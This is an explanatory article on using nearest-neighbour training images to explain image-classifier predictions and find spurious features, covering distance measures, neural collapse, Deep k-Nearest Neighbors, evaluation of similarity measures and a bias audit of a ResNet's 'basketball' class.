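# Nearest-neighbour explanations of image classifiers: using similar training images to find spurious features

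## What a nearest-neighbour explanation is

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "pier" or "basketball". It computes a set of internal numbers for each picture. A nearest-neighbour explanation of a prediction is a small set of training pictures whose internal numbers are closest to those of the picture being classified. A person then looks for features they share. If the classifier has labelled a delivery van "snowplough", and the ten closest training pictures all show vehicles on snowy roads, snow may have contributed to the mistake. The literature also calls the method explanation by example, case-based explanation or similarity-based explanation.

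Nearest-neighbour explanations are appealing in practice because they use training images, which anyone can look at. A modern classifier computes its label and scores using millions of adjustable numbers that a reader can't interpret individually.

### From pixels to class scores

Most current image classifiers are deep neural networks, which process an image in a sequence of steps called layers. The first layer takes the pixel values as input, and each later layer takes the list of numbers produced by the layer before it. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable weights, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs a new list. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) write the network as a nested function, which for three layers would be f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). They note that in a network that recognises objects, early layers typically detect shapes and colours,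 later layers detect parts of objects, and the last layer outputs the class.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network computes an output for a training picture with a known label, a loss function measures the error, and the training procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes over a large collection of pictures, the weights stay fixed, and the network classifies new pictures without using the training pictures.

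A layer's *representation* of an image is the list of numbers the layer produces for that image. The *last hidden layer* comes just before the layer that computes the class scores. In the larger versions of ResNet, a widely used network, its representation has 2,048 numbers. The final layer turns these into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A function called the softmax usually rescales the scores into positive values that add up to 1. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, warn that these values are unreliable estimates of confidence, even though they look like probabilities. This is one reason to check a prediction against the training data instead.

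Images get nearly the same score for every class if their representations in the last hidden layer are close enough together. This is part of the reason to expect such images to be related. The score for a class is s = w · h + b, where h is the image's representation, w is a list of weights for that class and b is a constant. Two images with representations h and h′ therefore differ in score by w · (h − h′), which is never larger than the length of w times the distance between h and h′. However, two images with the same score can have representations that are far apart.

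The network's final step can only weigh and add its inputs, so during training the earlier layers have to learn to arrange the pictures in a way that lets this step separate the classes. This tends to gather pictures of one class together. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, measured this tendency by retrieving the closest training example and checking whether its class matched the network's prediction. The classes matched 88% of the time on average when they compared representations from the last hidden layer by straight-line distance, and about 62% of the time when they compared the raw inputs.

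In a second test, however, the same researchers merged the original classes at random into two groups and trained the networks to tell only those groups apart. The closest training example came from the same original class as the test example 63% of the time in the last hidden layer and 64% of the time with raw inputs, so the last hidden layer no longer had an advantage. Closeness in that layer reflects the distinctions that the network had to learn in training, so a cat and a frog may well be neighbours if both were labelled only "animal".

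### ImageNet and ResNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and researchers commonly use the name for the part used in an annual recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's classification data as photographs from Flickr and other search engines, sorted into 1,000 classes, with exactly one label per image even if the image shows several objects. The 2012 edition has about 1.4 million images, and accuracy on it is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

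An image's single label may not name the object that makes it a neighbour. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the images researchers hold back to test models. They found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also contains a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, which all have their own ImageNet classes. A training image like this could be a neighbour because of its keyboard, even though its label is "computer mouse". The team did not relabel the training images, from which neighbours come, so the rates there may differ.

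*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of classifiers called ResNet, short for residual network. Layers in earlier designs computed a new output, but ResNet's layers learn a correction to add to their input. This made it feasible to train networks of up to 152 layers. A combination of ResNets won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest, and trained copies are free to download, so studies of how classifiers go wrong commonly use them.

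### Explanation by example

Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a neural network through its training cases in 1999, before these image classifiers were developed. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes their work, which was on medical prediction. Their network estimated the risk that a patient with pneumonia would die. To explain an estimate, they took the numbers in the network's hidden layer for that patient, computed the straight-line distance to the corresponding numbers for every patient in the training data, and returned the closest. The 1999 paper reported no detailed results on how well this worked and no trials with users.

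At about the same time, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology also paired a network with a search for similar cases, but compared the cases by their input features. One of their schemes set an input feature to zero, measured how much the network's output changed, and averaged this over the training data. The features that changed the output most got the greatest weight in the search. Keane and Kenny consider the Korean work more complete and suggest that few people followed Caruana's route because hidden layers are harder to interpret. For images, though, hidden layers have an obvious advantage, because a pixel doesn't have a fixed meaning the way a blood pressure reading does. The top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a shoe in the next.

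Keane and Kenny also give an example in which a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. The image's nearest neighbours are training images that look like sixes but are labelled "0". This suggests that the error came from faulty or ambiguous training data, which could not be inferred from the misread digit alone.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, classifies explanation by example as *post hoc*, meaning that it extracts useful information from a trained model without showing how the model works. He compares it to the way doctors cite case studies to support a treatment.

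Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, belong to the same category but mark regions of the input. A common method computes how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the score for a class, and colours the picture accordingly. A heatmap can point to an object but doesn't show whether the object's colour, shape or position mattered. Lipton also cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Neighbours don't show where in the image to look, but they supply other pictures to compare, in which a colour or a pose may recur.

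### Spurious features

A *spurious feature* is a property that correlates with a class in the training data but does not make an image belong to that class. Snow could be a spurious feature for snowploughs if nearly every training photograph of a snowplough shows a snowy road. A network that raises its "snowplough" score when an image contains snow will do well in training, and also in testing if the test photographs come from the same source. But it will misclassify a delivery van in a blizzard, and perhaps a snowplough parked in a depot in July.

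Ordinary accuracy figures can long fail to show that a classifier relies on spurious features, so researchers are interested in methods that might reveal it. Nearest neighbours have also been used for this outside vision. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) applies nearest-neighbour search to language models that predict whether one sentence follows from another, and reports that the neighbours of misclassified examples can reveal spurious correlations.

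### Three questions in one row of pictures

The van and its ten snowy neighbours raise three separate questions. People can easily treat these as one and conclude that the network called the van a snowplough because of the snow, and that it learned to do so from those ten pictures.

A viewer can see at least some of what the images have in common. But ten photographs of snowploughs share not only snow but also a road, a large vehicle seen from the front, orange paint and flat grey light. The pictures don't show which of these features matters most, and a viewer who already suspects snow will notice snow first.

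A model relies on a feature if its prediction changes when that feature alone changes. To test whether the network relies on snow, someone has to replace the snow around the van with dry asphalt, keep everything else the same, and run the network again. Looking at neighbours doesn't test this, because it doesn't change the image.

Dodge (2022) takes the objection further in *Position*, a paper against case-based explanation. He argues that explaining a decision by similar cases implies that the model decides by comparing cases, which is false unless the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something close to one. For other models, similar cases describe a decision without explaining it. He compares them to the bank robber Willie Sutton's reply when asked why he robbed banks, that this was where the money was. The reply gives a fact about banks but doesn't explain what led Sutton to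 rob them.

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, offers a partial defence. He argues that neighbours can serve as a simpler substitute for the model because most learning methods tend to put similar objects in the same class, though there will be exceptions. He adds that the measure of similarity must be meaningful, and that a user who cannot see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. The defence is stronger for neighbours found using the last hidden layer's activations than for arbitrary look-alikes, because the class scores depend on those activations. But a user cannot tell from the activations which property of the van put it among the snowploughs.

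Changing the classifier can also avoid the mismatch. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) describes models that use a trained network's representations to find the nearest training examples and predict the label by a vote among them, so the examples shown are the ones that produced the prediction. This answers Dodge's complaint about soundness, provided that the explanation includes every example used in the vote, since a smaller selection can have a different majority. It still does not show whether the snow affected the prediction, because the ten pictures could have been the closest due to the snow, the orange paint or the road.

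Every training image helped set the model's weights, and the nearest neighbours did not necessarily have the largest effect. Without the ten neighbours, training on hundreds of similar snowplough photographs might still have produced the same weights and the same error. The photographs of vans, which are further away, might have contributed more to the mistake. If they were all taken in summer, training would have tied the "van" score to dry roads. Training-data attribution estimates how a prediction would change without particular training images. It is a separate task from searching for similar images and uses different calculations.

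A photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football raises all three questions. A ResNet labelled it "basketball", and Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, presented the error as a case of bias connected with skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the photograph's nearest neighbours and found mostly Black basketball players, but they also noticed that the ball in those pictures looked much like the football Obama was throwing.

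## Retrieving the neighbours: layer, distance, image pool and number

Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the basketball players for the Obama photograph using a search with four settings: the layer whose representations are compared, the distance measure, the pool of images searched and the number of images returned. With other settings, the search could have returned different images for the same photograph and network.

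The search has four steps:

1. Run every image in the pool through the trained network, and store its label and its representation at the chosen layer.
2. Run the test image, meaning the image whose prediction needs explaining, through the same network and take its representation at the same layer.
3. Compute the distance from the test image's representation to each stored one.
4. Sort the pool by distance and show the k closest images with their labels and distances, where k is the chosen number.

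Step 1 happens only once per network. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. Their representations from ResNet's last hidden layer contain 2,048 numbers each and take up about 10 gigabytes in total. Step 3 then needs fewer than three billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds. All the images must be resized and cropped in the same way. Training procedures often flip and crop images at random, but the search must omit this step because it could give two copies of the same photograph different representations.

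### Three measures of closeness

Let a be the representation of the test image and b that of a candidate, each a list of n numbers. Most searches use one of three measures:

- Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²). The smallest value is the closest.
- The dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results: a · b = a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ. The largest value counts as the closest.
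- Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both lists, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where |a| = √(a · a). It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

These can disagree even with two numbers per image. Suppose the test image has the representation (2, 1) and the pool holds three candidates:

| Candidate | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
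|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 2) | 2.24 | **1.00** | 10 |
| B (2, 2) | **1.00** | 0.95 | 6 |
| C (6, 0) | 4.12 | 0.89 | **12** |

The nearest neighbour is A by cosine similarity, B by Euclidean distance and C by dot product. To see why this matters, imagine that the first number responds to snow and the second to orange paint. A then has the same mix of snow and paint as the test image at twice the strength, B has as much snow but more paint, and C has a lot of snow and no paint at all. Someone who saw only C would suspect snow, and someone who saw only B might suspect the paint. (In a real network, a single number rarely corresponds to one feature that a person could name.)

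One argument for ignoring length, as cosine similarity does, is that a representation's direction mostly decides which class wins. Doubling the representation h doubles the w · h part of every class score w · h + b, which widens the gaps between the scores but leaves their order unchanged if the constants b are small. If the search first rescales every representation to length 1, cosine similarity, the dot product and Euclidean distance all give the same neighbours, because the dot product then equals the cosine similarity and the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

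### Which layer to compare

In early layers, images are neighbours if they have similar colours and textures in similar places, so a snowy road might be a neighbour of a white tablecloth. In later layers, neighbours increasingly share a class. Papernot and McDaniel measured this in a network that sorts photographs of traffic signs into 43 classes. At each layer, they retrieved the 75 nearest training images and counted how many different labels these had. The number fell steadily from the first layer to the last.

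The last hidden layer is the natural choice for explaining a prediction, since the class scores depend on it alone. But a spurious feature often differs between images of the same class. For example, some snowploughs stand on snow and others on asphalt, and training does not push the network to separate them in its last hidden layer, because both have the same label.

One alternative is to join the representations from all layers into one long list. Early layers often have tens of thousands of numbers, so they can dominate the list, and the result may then mostly reflect the pixels. Another is to retrieve separate neighbours at several depths. If the misclassified van has vans as neighbours in a middle layer and snowploughs in the last hidden layer, the later layers caused the change. Papernot and Frosst show something similar with an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to make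 the network fail. As the alteration grows, the image's neighbours switch to the wrong class first in the output layer, then in the layer before it, and last in the earliest layer.

### Neural collapse

Training commonly continues after the network already labels every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what this late phase does to the last hidden layer. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image datasets, including ImageNet, and tracked the most accurate network for each combination. Four changes occurred together, which they named neural collapse:

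- The representations of the training images in a class bunched ever more tightly around their mean.
- The class means spread out until all were equally far from the overall mean and at equal angles to each other. With C classes, the cosine between any two then approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and almost zero for 1,000.
- The list of weights w for each class lined up with the mean of that class.
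- The network's prediction came to agree with a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

If collapse were complete, all the training photographs of snowploughs would have the same representation and be equally far from the van, so the "ten nearest" would be ten arbitrary snowploughs. If nine in ten of the training snowploughs stand on snow, about nine of the ten neighbours would show snow, whatever had caused the mistake. The neighbours' labels would only repeat the prediction because, as *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) notes, nearest-neighbour classification under full collapse gives the same answer as the highest class score.

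Most networks in use probably stop well short of complete collapse. *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, points out that complete collapse takes prolonged training after the error reaches zero, although the trend towards it appears earlier. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for collapse by fine-tuning a 50-layer ResNet on each of two image datasets used to study spurious features. Waterbirds has photographs of land birds and water birds, mostly against a matching background, and CelebA has celebrity faces with hair colour as the class and very few blond men. They measured the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them, which goes to zero under collapse. The ratio fell in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual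 training.

This is encouraging for nearest-neighbour explanations, but Hill and colleagues computed the ratio from 100,352 numbers per image. That is the size of the network's output before it averages each of 2,048 channels over a 7 by 7 grid of positions. A neighbour search normally uses the 2,048 averages, which may have collapsed further.

Even a class that looks collapsed can keep some internal structure. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, so that "airplane" and "dog" became one class. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on the five merged labels until its representations had collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. The researchers used these smaller clusters to reconstruct ten labels without looking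 at the original ones, then trained a simple classifier on the reconstructed labels. It correctly identified the original class of 93% of the test images, about as good as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

The ranking of neighbours within a class can therefore be informative even when the differences in distance are tiny. The same experiments showed that structure from the images appears early in training and that structure from the labels dominates later. A copy of the network saved partway through training might give more varied neighbours, though they would explain that copy's predictions and not the finished network's.

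Collapse is weaker in layers before the last hidden one, according to earlier work cited in *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026). The paper shows that the amount of collapse depends on how it is measured. It describes each class by a map of connections within a layer, modelled on maps of brain activity. By this measure, the variation within a class grows late in training.

### Which images to search

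A search of the whole training set can return images of any class. For the van, it might return six snowploughs, three vans and a fire engine, which would suggest that the van lies near a boundary between classes. A search limited to the predicted class would return ten snowploughs, even if a hundred photographs of vans were closer. Papernot and McDaniel searched only the predicted class for neighbours of the Obama photograph, so none could come from another class.

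Limiting the search to snowploughs loses nothing if the full search returns only snowploughs anyway, or if the question is which snowploughs the van most resembles. A search within the true class is also useful, because it shows the pictures that the network should have put closest. If the nearest training photographs of vans are much further away than the snowploughs, and all show dry roads, the training data may have had too few vans in snow. If the test image is in the training set, the search should skip it and any duplicates.

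Companies often release a trained network without its training images. Anyone who can read the network's hidden layers can still run other images through it and search those for neighbours. These neighbours show what the network represents as similar, but not which images it learned from. The method doesn't work if the network is available only through a service that returns labels, because there are no representations to compare.

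Held-out images of the same classes are the obvious substitute for the training set, but their mix of features may differ. Hill and colleagues note that birds and backgrounds are better balanced in the validation set of Waterbirds than in the training set. A search of the validation images would therefore tend to find fewer water birds on water, and could hide the correlation that the network learned in training.

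Held-out images may also collapse less than training images, but the evidence conflicts. Hill and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hui and co-workers, which found that only training images collapse. Yang and colleagues cite that study and one by Galanti and co-workers, which found collapse in test images and even in new classes. If Hui's group is right, held-out images would preserve more of the differences within a class, which would help in finding spurious features.

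Some recent studies build a small pool with known contents. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests whether planted shortcuts drive the predictions of classifiers that take both a picture and a text. These shortcuts are spurious features that the researchers added, such as a marker in the image or a line in the text naming a site. For each input, the method estimates how much the prediction depends on the image, the text and their combination, and compares this profile with its 25 nearest neighbours in a reference pool. The pools held 200 inputs for one task and 100 for the other, with four examples of each type of shortcut. For an input with a shortcut, at least 21 of the 25 neighbours therefore had to come from outside its type, which makes an input that follows the shortcut stand out as unusual. The method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, without false alarms.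 A small pool was evidently enough here, although the evaluation groups had at most 15 inputs each and the method compares profiles of reliance instead of representations.

Another way to avoid the problem is to train a network on data that the researchers control. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) did this with CIFAR-10. The researchers trained small networks to associate a patch with the class "dog" and then put the same patch on test photographs of ships. For each of five patched ships, they retrieved ten training images, chosen by estimated harm to the prediction instead of similarity, and checked whether the explanation pointed to the patch. It did so more strongly as the share of patched training images rose. An experiment like this can show whether a retrieval method can reveal a known spurious feature, but not which features a company's network uses.

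### How many neighbours

With a small k, each image carries a lot of weight. In a row of five neighbours, one odd photograph is a fifth of the evidence. A large k gives steadier proportions but includes images that are less like the test image. If only 20 training photographs show a vehicle on a snowy city street, a row of 75 neighbours has at least 55 that show something else. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, so 75 is about 6% of a class.

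Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours when a program counted the labels and ten when people looked at the pictures. This is sensible, because people can't reasonably study 75 photographs for every mistake.

Hanawa and colleagues measured how often the neighbours all belong to the predicted class as more of them are included. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the closest image by last-layer cosine similarity belonged to the predicted class 78% of the time, but all ten closest images did so only 33% of the time. If each neighbour had an independent 78% chance of matching, all ten would match in about 8% of cases, so the mismatches must be concentrated among certain test images, whose neighbours come from a mixture of classes. Mixed labels among the neighbours are a useful sign that the test image is difficult.

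Some training images, usually called hubs, turn up as neighbours of a great many test images. With the dot product, images become hubs because their vectors are long. In the example above, C ranks above both A and B for every test image whose first number is positive and larger than its second. More generally, Hanawa and colleagues show that a long candidate ranks above a shorter one if the long candidate's length times its cosine similarity to the test image exceeds the shorter one's length, even if the shorter one points in exactly the same direction as the test image. For C this product is 6 × 0.89, or about 5.4, while A has a length of about 4.5.

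On CIFAR-10, they found that several measures built on dot products kept returning the same few images, whatever the test image's class, and that the representations of these images had extremely large lengths. Cosine similarity removes this cause because it divides by length. Hubs can still occur when representations contain thousands of numbers, since a representation near the middle of the data is fairly close to many others. Hubs can mislead a search for spurious features, because one that happens to show snow would appear next to the van, a bus and a tractor, and would suggest snow each time.

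### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel developed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) mainly to measure how well the training data support a prediction. DkNN leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces only its final choice of a class.

DkNN first finds the k training images nearest to the test image at every layer, using cosine similarity. Comparing the test image with every training image at each layer would be slow, so DkNN uses locality-sensitive hashing, which turns each representation into a short code and tends to give similar representations the same code. A simple version divides the space with random planes and records which side of each plane a representation is on. DkNN then compares the test image only with the training images that share a code with it. This is much faster, but it can miss a true neighbour whose code differs.

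Next, for each possible class, DkNN counts how many neighbours across all layers have a different label. Papernot and McDaniel call this count the nonconformity. Suppose a network for handwritten digits has four layers and k is 75, which makes 300 neighbours. If 240 of them have the label "3", 40 have the label "5" and the remaining 20 have other labels, the nonconformity is 60 for "3" and 260 for "5".

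To judge whether 60 is high, DkNN uses a calibration set of labelled images not used in training. It computes each calibration image's nonconformity with its correct label. Then, for every class, it calculates the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least as high as the test image's for that class. If 90 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 60 or more, the share for "3" is 12%. If three have 260 or more, the share for "5" is 0.4%.

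DkNN predicts the class with the largest share, and that share is the prediction's *credibility*. It also reports a *confidence*, which is 1 minus the second-largest share. In this example, it predicts "3" with 99.6% confidence but only 12% credibility. No other digit fits nearly as well, but the image is an unusual "3".

In the 2018 experiments, with k = 75, DkNN was about as accurate as the original networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its accuracy was 99.1%, compared with 99.2% for the original network. The researchers then gave the digit network images from NotMNIST, which shows the letters A to J in computer fonts, so every possible answer was wrong. DkNN's credibility averaged 6% on these images, while the softmax confidence averaged 33%. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, credibility averaged 15% and softmax confidence 52%.

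These pairs of figures are hard to compare directly. Credibility is a rank among calibration images, so up to about one in ten ordinary images will score 10% or less. Softmax confidence was almost always above 80% on ordinary test images, so 33% is also a steep drop. A fairer comparison would have both methods reject the same share of ordinary images and count how many of the letters each one rejected.

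Low credibility is a good reason to distrust a prediction, but a prediction that relies on a spurious feature can still have high credibility. If nearly all the snowploughs in the training set stand on snow, a van in a blizzard may have snowploughs as neighbours at every layer. DkNN would then call it a snowplough with high credibility, because the training data support the mistake.

Later methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs often use simpler geometry. *MahaVar* measures the distance from an image to each class in the last hidden layer and uses how much these distances vary between classes. This avoids searching for individual neighbours, but provides no similar training images for a person to inspect.

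### Testing the measures

Hanawa and colleagues check whether similar images share a class (here called the same-class test) and, when classes are merged into groups, whether they share an original class (the same-subclass test). They also put the common similarity measures through a randomised-model test, which ranks the training images by similarity to a test image, once with the trained network and once with an untrained copy that has random weights. If the two rankings agree closely, the measure reflects little of what the network has learned.

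| Measure | Randomised-model test | Same class (average) | Same subclass (average) | Same subclass (MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw input | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 | 0.29 |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 | 0.29 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 | 0.32 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.22 |
| Cosine, all layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 | 0.71 |
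| Cosine, gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 | 0.54 |

The last row compares gradients instead of representations. An image's gradient lists how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the error on that image. Two images have similar gradients if training on them would push the weights in the same direction. Hanawa and colleagues recommend this measure because it passed the randomised-model test and had the best averages on the other two tests.

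Gradient similarity's near-perfect score on the same-class test is partly a result of how it is calculated. The researchers show that, for a single-layer model, the gradient similarity of two images is the cosine between their inputs multiplied by the cosine between their errors (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer). The cosine between the errors can be negative only if the images have different labels. The calculation uses the predicted class as the test image's label, so it favours training images of that class. Like a search limited to the predicted class, it can leave out close images from other classes.

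The same-subclass test matters most for finding spurious features. A search limited to the predicted class would always pass the same-class test, even if it chose images at random, but the viewer needs the images within that class that are most like the one being explained. Snowploughs on snow and snowploughs on asphalt are in effect two unlabelled subclasses. If a measure can't match a cat with another cat when both are labelled only "animal", there is little reason to trust it to match snow with snow. The features its neighbours share may then just be ones that are common in the class.

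The averages are a poor guide for image classifiers, because they also cover models for text and for tables of measurements. The average for gradients also includes six simple models without hidden layers, on which the last-layer measures could not be used. Over the seven neural networks alone, the average subclass score for gradients is about 0.72.

The table's last column shows results for MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier and the largest network in the study. A random guess would be right about one time in five, since each merged group had about five original classes. Last-layer cosine similarity scored 0.32, barely better than comparing raw pixels. Joining all the layers did best, with 0.71. This measure failed the randomised-model test because of high correlations on other datasets, including 0.78 on MNIST, but its correlation for MobileNetV2 was only 0.02. The last-layer dot product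 also failed the test, mainly because of a correlation of 0.85 on a tabular dataset of vehicle measurements. Its correlations on CIFAR-10 were close to zero, so its low subclass score is a better reason to avoid it for photographs.

Differences in method may explain the gap between the score of 0.32 and the 93% that Yang and colleagues achieved from the last hidden layer. They merged only two classes at a time, and they found the original classes by clustering all the training images. Clustering can pick up weak structure that a single closest image misses, so the last hidden layer may well contain the relevant detail even when a plain search for neighbours doesn't reveal it.

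Gradient similarity also did better within a class in a later comparison. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) repeated the same-class and same-subclass tests with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. It compared a compressed form of gradient similarity with its own method, which weights dot products from the last hidden layer. Both scored 0.868 on the same-class test, but on the same-subclass test gradient similarity scored 0.841 and the paper's method scored 0.486.

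Gradients take a lot of time and memory to compare, however, because each has one number per weight, and a network can have millions of weights. Without compression, the search for a single CIFAR-10 test image took more than an hour and a half. The compressed version needed about 18 minutes of preparation and 5.5 gigabytes of memory, after which each search took a fraction of a second. The last-layer method needed 42 seconds and 21 megabytes.

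These subclass scores all measure whether neighbours show the same type of object. None of the tests measured whether neighbours match in background, lighting or pose, which are common spurious features. A feature that changes the class scores must also change the activations in the last hidden layer, so neighbours might match on it more often than the scores for cats and frogs suggest, but only a test on the feature itself can show whether they do.

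### Checks before trusting a retrieval

A few inexpensive checks can catch most of these problems before anyone starts to interpret the pictures:

- Search for some training images without removing them from the pool. By Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, each should come back as its own nearest neighbour. If it doesn't, the stored images probably went through different resizing or cropping.
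- Repeat the search with raw pixels and with an untrained copy of the network. If many of the same neighbours come back, they owe little to what the network learned.
- Compare the distance to the tenth neighbour with the distances to random images of the same class. If these are nearly equal, the order within the class may be close to arbitrary, and an earlier layer or gradient similarity is worth trying.
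- Label a few hundred images for a visible difference within a class, such as snow or no snow. Neighbours should match on it more often than random images from that class do.
- Run the search for a thousand unrelated images and list the training images that appear most often. Give these hubs little weight wherever they turn up.
- If the search uses hashing or another shortcut, compare it with a full search for a sample of images.
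- Change k, the measure and the pool one at a time. If snow is common among the ten nearest images but not among the twenty nearest, or disappears when Euclidean distance replaces cosine similarity, the first row was a weak reason to suspect it.

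## The Obama photograph: skin colour, the ball or something else

The photograph shows Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium. The network has to choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for every picture. These include "basketball", "rugby ball", "soccer ball" and several other balls, but not American footballs, so it could not have labelled the ball correctly. That does not explain why it chose "basketball" when a rugby ball is much closer in shape.

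Stock and Cisse investigated the error by auditing the whole basketball class, using a ResNet with 101 layers. They had first checked how many of the network's mistakes were real by showing each misclassified validation image and its predicted class to five crowd workers and asking whether the class was relevant. When they accepted every prediction that at least four workers agreed with, the error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47%. Many of the supposed mistakes had named another object in the picture, but that can't explain a prediction of "basketball" for a photograph without a basketball in it.

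### Choosing typical and untypical images

The audit compares prototypes, which are images typical of a class as the network has learned it, with criticisms, which fit the class badly. An existing method called MMD-critic chooses both by similarity. From a collection of n images, it looks for a small set S of prototypes that maximises

J(S) = (2 / (n|S|)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1 / |S|²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where |S| is the number of prototypes and k measures how similar two images are. The first sum pairs every image in the collection with every prototype, so it rewards prototypes that resemble many images. The second pairs the prototypes with each other and penalises near-duplicates. The criticisms are then images that the prototypes represent poorly.

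MMD-critic's formula makes no reference to where one class ends and the next begins. Stock and Cisse instead measured how much they had to alter an image before the network's prediction changed. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which lists how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error, and moved every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. One version of this step is

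x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

where ε is the size of the step. They then ran the network on the altered image and repeated the step if necessary. The result is an adversarial example.

The number of steps is a rough measure of distance to the class boundary. If the network is close to linear around the image, each step reduces the gap between the score for "basketball" and the next-highest score by about the same amount, so a gap of 6 that shrinks by 1.5 per step closes after four steps. An image may keep the label "basketball" for many steps because its gap is large, or because small pixel changes have little effect on the gap.

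Images that keep their class for many steps are the natural prototypes, and images that change class at once are the natural criticisms. One sentence in the paper reverses this and calls the images misclassified after one step the prototypes. This is probably a slip, because if it were correct, the audit's result would mean the opposite of what the paper concludes. Stock and Cisse also interpret their prototypes in the same sense as those of a simpler method they tested for comparison, which takes prototypes from predictions with a probability above 0.9 and criticisms from those below 0.1.

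To check the selection, the researchers showed crowd workers a target image and six groups of images, each representing a class, and asked which group the target belonged to. Some workers saw six prototypes per class, and others saw three prototypes and three criticisms. The researchers discarded answers that took under 20 seconds or over three minutes, which left 1,600 answers.

| How the images were chosen | Prototypes and criticisms | Prototypes only |
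|---|---|---|
| Adversarial steps | 57.06% | 55.02% |
| MMD-critic | 50.64% | 53.18% |
| Class probability | 49.36% | 52.44% |

Workers who saw random images from each class were right 49.80% of the time. Guessing would give about 17%, so most of the success came from simply seeing pictures of the class.

Adversarial steps beat MMD-critic by 6.4 percentage points, but each method's success rate has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in six. Stock and Cisse write that adding criticisms always helped, but the success rate fell by about three points for the other two methods. The test therefore gives only weak support for choosing images by adversarial steps. It also measured whether people could recognise a class, which is a different skill from noticing a spurious feature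 in it.

### Who appears in the typical images

For the basketball class, Stock and Cisse counted how many images showed at least one Black person and how many showed at least one white person:

| Images | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because some images show both Black and white people. By these figures, at least 34% of the prototypes show Black people and no white people, compared with at most 10% of the criticisms. Stock and Cisse concluded that the network had learned a biased representation of the class, in which images of Black people are typical even though the training images are almost evenly balanced.

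The contrast is large, but the paper calls the images only a "reduced subset" and doesn't say how many there were. The percentages would fit 50 prototypes and 50 criticisms, but also nine and ten. The figure showing some of these images has a caption that identifies them as test images, while the 53% and 55% are for the training images. If the audit also used test images, part of the difference could come from the two sets having different mixes of people.

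Skin colour may also correlate with other properties of the photographs. Suppose the Black players in ImageNet appear mainly in close-up photographs of professional games, and the white players more often in school gyms or group portraits. A network that responded to large jerseys and a crowded arena would then pick out mostly Black players as typical, even if skin colour had no effect on its scores. The counts can't distinguish this from a direct effect of skin colour.

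Stock and Cisse did not know why the network had learned this pattern, but they suggested that Black people might be more common in the basketball class than in other classes. This could matter a lot even though Black and white people appear in basketball images about equally often. Suppose that a Black person appears in 53% of basketball images and 4% of all other images, and a white person in 55% and 25%. (The basketball figures are real, but the other two are invented.) A Black person in the picture would then multiply the odds of "basketball" by about 13 (53/4), and a white person by only 2.2 (55/25). Training pushes a network to use any such difference that helps separate the classes.

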